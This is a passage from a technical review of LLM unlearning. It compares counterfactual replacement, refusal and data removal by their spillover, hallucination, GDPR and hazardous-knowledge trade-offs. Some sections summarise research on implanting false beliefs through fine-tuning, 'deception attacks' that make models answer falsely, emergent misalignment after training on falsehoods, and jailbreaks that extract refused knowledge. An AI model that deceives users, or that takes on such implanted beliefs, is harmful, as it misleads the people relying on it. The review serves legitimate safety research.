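All three replacement methods lowered *R* by at least 0.25 on Llama-3, compared with about 0.05 for the suppression methods. The published ratio for plain counterfactual tuning is 1.24, but the other published figures give 0.326/0.299, or 1.09. By the same calculation, the published ratio for preference training on false passages should be corrected to 0.47. Neither correction changes the order of the methods.

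On Mistral, the contrast is less clear. Plain counterfactual tuning lowered *R* by 0.113, only slightly more than the 0.104 for refusal training with a preference loss. Its drop in *R* is larger relative to the amount forgotten mainly because it produced less forgetting.

Llama-3's apparent gain in truthfulness under the refusal methods is probably an artefact, as Ye and colleagues themselves suspect. A model that declines to answer can't invent anything, so a test that penalises invention favours refusal even on questions the model could have answered correctly. In Ye and colleagues' test of retained knowledge, the refusal methods did most of their damage on direct questions, the format in which the model had learned to refuse. In Jin and colleagues' tests, full refusal training lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 85.3 to 45.6 for direct questions, but only from 95.6 to 86.9 for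 fill-in-the-blank sentences. Preference training on false passages lowered both scores by about 35 points, so its damage didn't depend on the format.

*R* itself is harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues don't explain how they scored it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) designed the benchmark, *HaluEval*, to have a model read somebody else's answer and judge whether it contains a hallucination. That tests whether the model recognizes hallucinations, but spillover concerns what the model itself writes.

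The difference matters because a change in how often a model says yes could alter its recognition score. Human annotators found hallucinations in 977 of HaluEval's 5,000 ChatGPT replies to general queries, so a model that always answered "yes, this contains a hallucination" would score about 20%, and one that always answered "no" would score about 80%. Llama 2 scored 20.5% in the original tests, possibly because it nearly always said yes. Sun and colleagues found that their substituted model said yes to every statement they gave it, and a bias like this could lower *R* without the model inventing anything.

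The refusal result makes this explanation less likely. No constant answer could reach 0.918 on those queries, and refusal training is unlikely to have made an 8-billion-parameter model so good at spotting other people's errors. Ye and colleagues therefore probably had the models write replies and measured how many contained hallucinations, though the published details don't confirm this. If so, the fall from 0.708 to 0.454 is fairly direct evidence of spillover.

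The HaluEval result comes from this one preprint, which reports a single random seed. Older results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer true statements to common misconceptions, give it some support. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, full preference training on false passages lowered Llama-3's score from 36.8 to 31.5, the lowest of any method. They suggested that rewarding a model for fabricating facts about one person encourages it to hallucinate. But refusal training with adapters also lowered the score, to 33.6, so false targets can't be the only cause.

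Fine-tuning on new information can make a model less reliable even when the information is true. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on new knowledge increased hallucination. Training the same models on an equal number of true but unfamiliar passages would be a useful control for Ye and colleagues' experiment. If *R* fell just as far, the cause would be the passages' novelty, not their falsehood.

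### Why did AltPO seem harmless on TOFU?

In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala and colleagues reported no loss of general ability. On TOFU's 10% split, Llama-2's Model Utility stayed at 0.62. On RWKU, AltPO cost Llama-3 43% of its retained accuracy. The two experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | TOFU (Mekala and colleagues) | RWKU (Ye and colleagues) |
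|---|---|---|
| Forgotten knowledge | Invented authors, learned by fine-tuning | Famous people, learned in pretraining |
| Retain term in the loss | Yes | None described |
| Retained knowledge in the test | Other invented authors, real authors, general facts | Facts linked to the forgotten person |
| Choice of settings | Search that favoured high utility | No search described |
| Test of invented answers elsewhere | None | HaluEval |

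The retain term is probably the most important difference. RWKU deliberately supplies no retain texts, and Ye and colleagues don't mention adding any. Mekala and colleagues had already noted that Jin and colleagues' preference training made the model hallucinate about people it wasn't meant to forget, and they expected their own retain term to prevent this.

The AltPO paper doesn't test the method without its retain term, but its gradient ascent results show how much such a term can matter, with Model Utility on the 10% split at 0.35 without it and 0.64 with it. Gu and colleagues' results on TOFU suggest that retain data also matters when training on replacement answers, since utility fell when they trained without it.

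Utility fell by only 13% to 18%, though, much less than the 43% loss on RWKU, so the retain term may not be the whole explanation. TOFU's fictional authors are mostly unconnected with one another, so a false answer about one doesn't contradict what the model knows about the rest. King's life is connected to films, co-authors and towns that the model learned about from many texts. A false account of his life can therefore disrupt more of the model's established knowledge, and RWKU tests those connections.

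TOFU's utility score is also easier to protect because the retain term trains the model on part of the test, the questions about the remaining invented authors. It doesn't train the model on the parts about real authors and general facts. Mekala and colleagues also searched over learning rates and retain-term weights, using a formula that penalised any fall in utility. A developer could reasonably do the same, but such a search will find settings that do little harm on the chosen measure if such settings exist.

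AltPO's utility on TOFU was somewhat lower in later reruns. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 0.55, 0.54 and 0.56 for AltPO on the 1%, 5% and 10% splits, compared with 0.62 for Ji and colleagues' assistant model. In Mekala and colleagues' own experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, utility fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a utility of 0.57 for AltPO on Llama-3.2-1B, but a Forget Quality of about 10⁻⁶, far below the 0.05 threshold for successful forgetting. The original result was therefore somewhat favourable to AltPO, but none of the reruns showed nearly as much damage as on RWKU.

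In Ye and colleagues' comparison, gradient ascent, a suppression method, did much less damage than replacement under the same conditions. The retain term can't explain this difference, since they don't describe one for any method. It is quite possible that replacement needs retain data more than suppression does, and that the difference mostly disappears with enough of it.

One result on real people supports that possibility. When Li and colleagues tested CiPO, which includes a retain term, accuracy on retained questions rose slightly. But they used a different model and different questions, and didn't measure hallucination on unrelated subjects. A more direct test would run AltPO on RWKU with and without true passages about the target's neighbours.

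### How much does consistency help?

Ye and colleagues blame much of the Retain Cost on knowledge conflict, and their mixing experiment allows a rough estimate of its share. They don't give a baseline for that experiment, but if the original Llama-3 scores apply, the Retain Cost can be calculated for each mixture:

| Share of consistent passages | Forget accuracy lost | Retained accuracy lost | Retain Cost |
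|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.435 | 0.349 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.414 | 0.287 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.547 | 0.355 | 0.65 |

Making all the passages consistent lowers the Retain Cost by about a fifth, to roughly the level of AltPO in the main comparison, but it is still about twice that of Negative Preference Optimization. Most of the improvement is already present when 90% of the passages are consistent. At that level, the model forgot no more than before but retained more. This weakens the claim that even a small share of conflicting passages spoils the result, at least as measured by Retain Cost.

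The training settings may matter more than consistency. Plain counterfactual tuning on unconstrained passages caused a drop of 1.30 in the main comparison and 0.80 here, a difference more than three times the effect of removing the conflicts. Ye and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also didn't measure HaluEval in the mixing experiment, so we don't know whether consistent passages reduce invention elsewhere. TruthfulQA scores give no sign that they do, since they stayed between 0.503 and 0.513 for every mixture.

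### Can false answers change a model's wider behaviour?

Training on falsehoods may also affect more than factual accuracy. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless but false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the model unrelated questions to test for misalignment, meaning harmful or otherwise undesirable conduct.

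For mathematics, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general capability. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model rated the answers as more clearly false. After training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones higher probability in multiple-choice questions. This resembles the Llama-3 results on RWKU, where performance fell far more when the model had to write facts than when it chose among options.

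Plausible replacements should be closer to the mild end of this scale, so the 60% figure isn't a forecast for unlearning. The second experiment is more relevant, because it changed one fact at a time. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model already favoured, and trained it to assert a false one. A linear probe then scored how true the model's internal activations made each version look:

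$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

High surviving belief means the model asserts the false outcome but still represents the real one as true. The models with the highest surviving belief gave the most misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

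They also compared two prompts for producing the false answers, both of which they removed before fine-tuning. One told the model to assert the false outcome and never acknowledge that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the outcome was true. Training on answers from the coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This gives developers another reason to write one consistent false life. However, a model that consistently treats the false life as true may behave better in general but differs more from a retain model.

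The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that belief is the cause. The two versions also differed in wording, enough for a simple word-counting classifier to tell them apart. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only Qwen and Gemma models, using likelihood training with adapters. They didn't test preference losses, so their results don't show how AltPO would behave. AltPO makes the old answer less likely as well as making new ones more likely, so it might leave less surviving belief, or it might only hide the belief from the output. A developer could find out by running the probe and the misalignment questions on an AltPO model.

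Mixing correct answers into the training data also appears to limit the damage. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on false answers in one subject and true answers in four others were wrong on 45% to 92% of questions in the first subject, but on only 3% to 5% elsewhere. The true answers work much like a retain term, and the result again suggests that spillover isn't inevitable. Ye and colleagues argue that hallucination would be harder to correct than excessive refusal, but they didn't try mixing in true answers or retraining on them afterwards.

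Another option is to adjust the learning rate according to the loss. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that this preserves reliability better than ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B. Nobody appears to have tried it with replacement answers, which need a large change on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. If the method trains more gently on those tokens, it might reduce the intended forgetting along with the side effects.

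Even with retain data, a model that scores well on general tests may still have side effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on harmful data showed no misalignment on general questions after that data was diluted or followed by fine-tuning on harmless data, but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training data. For an unlearned model, such prompts would be questions about the forgotten person and similar people, so developers should check for side effects on those questions as well as on standard benchmarks.

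## Which knowledge suits replacement, and which suits refusal or removal?

Training on replacements can damage neighbouring knowledge and make a model invent answers on other subjects, so a developer needs a good reason to prefer it to refusal or removal. Removal here means that the final model never trains on the material. A developer can filter the material out before pretraining, or can prepare for later deletion requests with SISA, an approach described in a survey by Qiu and colleagues. The developer splits the training data into parts and saves copies of the model trained on different parts. After a deletion request, training restarts from a copy that hasn't seen the data to be deleted. This gives a firm guarantee, but the copies take up a lot of storage, and SISA can't help with a model already trained without it. For language models, researchers have mostly applied it to fine-tuning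 after pretraining.

The results so far suggest four criteria for choosing between replacement, refusal and removal. The first is how many distinctive names are associated with the target. Swapping names works because it changes the words a model uses to identify which story or person a text is about, so it has little effect on a text without such words.

The number of outside facts connected to the target also matters, because each may reveal the original answer to a user or contradict the replacement. If each of 20 connected facts had an independent 5% chance of revealing the original, the chance that at least one did would be 64%.

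A developer should also consider how much harm a false answer would do if somebody believed it. Believing that Hogwarts comes from a series called "Harry Hex" does a reader very little harm, but a person could lose their job over a false criminal record.

Finally, the developer may need to hide that anything was removed. A refusal reveals the removal unless the model responds the same way to questions about any unfamiliar subject. A replacement answer may hide it better, although classifiers can still recognise some unlearned models.

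The table applies these criteria to six kinds of target. The ratings are judgements, and the last column shows how far experiments support each choice.

| Target | Distinctive names | Outside connections | Harm if believed | Need to hide removal | Best choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional universe | Many | Few | Low | Low | Generic replacement | Tested, but forgetting was incomplete |
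| Exact copyrighted wording | Varies | Few | Low | Low | Generic replacement or an output filter | Replacement tested, filter inferred |
| Private person's details | One or two | Few | High | High | Generic replacement that leads to "I don't know" | Partly tested |
| Public figure | Several | Very many | High | Rarely possible | Refusal, limited to sensitive details | Mostly inferred |
| Non-fiction ideas | Few | Very many | Medium to high | Low | Usually none; otherwise removal | Inferred |
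| Hazardous technical knowledge | Many, but shared with harmless science | Many | High for honest users | Low to medium | Removal, with other safeguards added | Tested on biology questions |

### Fiction and exact wording

A fictional universe is the most promising target for replacement. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that the distinctive names and expressions in the Harry Potter books may have helped their method. Most facts about an invented world also connect only to one another, and believing a false one would harm few readers.

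Harry Potter's fame probably made knowledge of the series harder to replace. Eldan and Russinovich point out that the series appears throughout the training data of many models, so even a slight hint in a prompt may trigger a string of related completions. A little-known fantasy series with as many invented words would probably be easier to replace. No experiment has tested this directly, but To and Le's larger models, which knew more about Harry Potter before unlearning, also leaked more afterward.

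The trivia tests showed that, even on this favourable target, replacement changed what the model wrote more than what it could answer. The method therefore suits a developer who wants a model to stop producing Harry Potter material in stories and conversation, but not one who has promised that the model can no longer answer questions about the plot.

A copyright holder who objects to long quotations needs less than this. The model only has to stop continuing a passage word for word, and choosing an ordinary alternative token in enough places will do that. Lee and colleagues' subtraction stopped nearly all of the excess copying but left most of the knowledge of the novels in place. Distinctive names matter little here because Dong and colleagues' method lowers the score of whichever token comes next in the text, without a dictionary.

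An output filter that blocks replies containing long matches with the protected text might be simpler still, and it would avoid the side effects of training. But it works only while the developer controls access to the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

### Why ideas are harder to replace

Eldan and Russinovich expected non-fiction and textbooks to be harder to unlearn than fiction, because such texts contain fewer unique terms and convey ideas and cultural perspectives that the method might not reach. They did not test this, but they wrote that the method would need adapting.

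Replacement would fail on a sentence like this one from an economics textbook, which has no distinctive name to swap: "When frost destroys half the coffee crop, the price of coffee rises." If a developer changes "coffee" to "tea", the original model will still predict "rises", because the prediction depends on the relation between supply and price. Subtracting a reinforced model might lower the score for "rises", but the training label could then be "falls", which contradicts what the model learned from many other texts.

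The prediction may not need to change. A retain model trained on everything except this textbook would still learn about supply and prices from newspapers and other textbooks, so it would also predict "rises". To forget the book, the model would have to forget its wording and perhaps its examples, but not the idea. The developer would need to remove the idea only if it appeared nowhere else or if the forget set included every text that explained it.

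Copyright supports the same conclusion because it generally protects an author's expression, not the ideas. A publisher's complaint about a textbook is therefore often about exact wording, and there are better methods for dealing with that.

A developer could still try to replace an idea with a false one. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* describes a similar experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. The model then used the false law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers gave it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it identified the real one. Across the study's three groups of false claims, models chose a claim over the truth less often in this comparison the more it conflicted with what they had already learned.

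This would be close to the worst outcome for unlearning, because a student who asked for help with a calculation would get a wrong answer, while someone who already suspected the truth could get the model to confirm it. Less basic ideas might be easier to replace, since fewer other facts would contradict the new version.

The form of the training data is another obstacle. Mekala and colleagues state in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* that AltPO works on facts written as questions and answers and would need adapting for other formats. A model can easily vary the short answer to "Where was she born?", but "Why do prices rise after a poor harvest?" needs an explanation, and a false explanation needs its own causes and examples. Several such explanations could easily contradict one another.

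Generic replacement may work even when there are no names to replace. Gandikota and colleagues contrast expert prompts with novice prompts, which requires no dictionary, so their method might work for a specialised theory. It would probably not help with an idea that novices also know.

There is little direct evidence on whether replacement suits general ideas. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) lists benchmarks built around the Harry Potter series, hazardous knowledge, prominent people, lesser-known historical facts, invented authors, invented novels and news articles. None of them tests whether a model can forget an ordinary theory or argument. The paper also notes that material added by fine-tuning isn't entangled with a model's other knowledge as it would be in a deployed system. General ideas are probably more entangled than any other target in the table, so good results on invented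 authors are weak evidence that a method will work on general ideas.

### Real people: erasure and accuracy

A counterfactual answer about a living person can create a legal problem as well as a technical one. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

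Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, whether true or false. Suppose Mara Dell, the author born in Kuwait City, were a real person who asked a company to erase her birthplace. If the company trained its model to answer "Lima" instead, it would be responding to an erasure request by producing inaccurate personal data. It might also have stored hundreds of training passages that attach her real name to an invented childhood. This is an inference from the two articles, not a court's ruling.

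The original fact may also still count as personal data if people can recover it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries. A replacement that fails when a user rewords the question would probably not meet this standard, and one that a little retraining can undo might not either.

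Privacy campaigners have already filed complaints about false personal information that models generated by accident. In April 2024, the Austrian group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about the person. In March 2025, noyb filed another complaint after ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and included true details about his family in the same answer. A developer that trains a model to give counterfactual answers about people would presumably choose milder falsehoods, but would be producing them deliberately.

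A refusal avoids the accuracy problem because it makes no claim about the person, and it takes less work to prepare. In their 2026 paper on counterfactual training, Ye and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on unrelated knowledge can partly correct excessive refusal, the main side effect of this approach, while restoring truthfulness usually takes a lot of further training. That is plausible, but they didn't compare how much training the two repairs need.

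The main argument for replacement is privacy. If a model answers questions about everybody in a small town but refuses to answer any about Mara Dell, the refusal suggests that she asked for her data to be erased. But if the model normally says "I don't know" about private individuals, the same reply about her reveals nothing.

Generic replacement can produce an "I don't know" reply without training on refusals, as it did when Liu and colleagues averaged over 20 substitute names. This reply seems best for a private person, because it makes no false claim and resembles how a well-behaved chat model answers questions about someone unfamiliar. Mekala and colleagues leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" or imitate a retain model that might invent an answer. They suggest developers adjust this behaviour after the forgetting step. For real people, the GDPR's accuracy rule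 is a strong reason to choose "I don't know".

Most of the evidence about private people comes from stand-ins, such as TOFU's invented authors or the obscure historical figures in Liu and colleagues' tests. A real request may point to a web page, which the developer would have to turn into question-answer pairs before using AltPO. Any fact left out of those pairs might remain in the model. If the data entered the model only through later fine-tuning, for example on a company's customer records, the developer could use SISA and wouldn't need a replacement.

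Facts about public figures are much less suitable for replacement, because they connect to films, elections, relatives and colleagues, and nobody would believe that a model had never heard of a former president. Public figures also often have a weaker legal claim to erasure, because Article 17 of the GDPR exempts processing necessary for freedom of expression and information.

Ye and colleagues used 200 public figures because facts about them are easy to test, not because anyone had asked for those facts to be forgotten. They warn that the same methods could suppress true public information or plant biased associations. A refusal to answer a question about a politician at least shows voters that something is missing, which a convincing false biography would hide. If a public figure has good grounds for having one detail removed, such as a home address, the developer could train the model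 to refuse requests for only that detail. Refusals tend to spread to related questions, as noyb's first complaint suggests, so the developer would also need to check that the model still answers other questions about the person.

### Would false technical text stop misuse?

The argument for replacement is strongest for hazardous technical knowledge. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, and a jailbreak may extract it. If the model instead treated false information as true, a successful jailbreak would produce only the false version.

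*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* offers some evidence that hazardous knowledge suits replacement. Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned models on incorrect information about hazardous topics, and the models almost always gave it instead of what they had known, even under jailbreaking prompts. The models' other capabilities and safety behaviour didn't change. The researchers call this a proof of concept in a simple setting. Models trained this way may also still contain the original information.

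In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested false text combined with removal, on a larger scale. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They measured what the models knew with questions that biologists had written as a safer stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

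Filtering alone worked fairly well. The pipeline first searched each document for a list of technical terms, then in some versions passed the matches to a small classifier. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. On four-option questions, accuracy was 43.6% for the unfiltered model and 33.9% for one of the filtered models. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the accuracy above chance. The score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 45.7% to 44.7%.

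O'Brien and colleagues tested whether false information would add protection. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a collection of biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was so heavily altered that it was partly nonsense. They mixed these documents into the last stage of training for the filtered models.

The false documents had no convincing benefit. They seemed to make the models slightly slower to relearn the subject when an attacker fine-tuned them, but only on multiple-choice questions. On other tests, they often raised the models' scores. Since false statements shouldn't teach the true answers, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing. Multiple-choice tests allow such guessing, and always picking the longest option scores 46% on the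 full version of the benchmark. For this reason, the researchers had already removed many questions that a model could answer from the options alone.

This result is weaker evidence against replacement than it may seem, because the filtered models had little knowledge left to replace. On questions without listed options, they already scored at about chance, so false documents could hardly lower their scores. The Anthropic researchers, by contrast, started with models that knew the subject and checked which version of the facts the models gave.

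The two groups also wrote their documents differently. Anthropic's researchers began with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim was true and wrote every document to fit it. They later found that a pipeline fault had withheld this description from the model writing the first drafts. This made some drafts inconsistent, and those drafts apparently implanted beliefs less well. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote each paper separately, which they think probably failed to give the models a coherent set of false beliefs.

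O'Brien and colleagues tried another form of substitution, training chat models with 1.7 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests but give useless answers. This training was largely ineffective under attack. Circuit breaking did protect the models. It trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. Because the models were small and the test covered a wide range of harmful requests, these results provide little evidence about replacing knowledge of one technical subject.

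Removal has better support. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards they were compared with. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, reports that filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while preserving useful capabilities.

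Filtering can't repair a model already trained on the material, and it doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Training a model on a false belief might fail in a similar way, since the model trained on the false law of gravity identified the real one when given both.

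False technical text also puts honest users at risk. A laboratory safety officer who asks how to handle a dangerous sample could be harmed by following a deliberate error. The developer could announce that the model contains false information about certain subjects, but that would also warn attackers. A developer who removes the knowledge instead doesn't face this choice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a restricted database only for trusted researchers.
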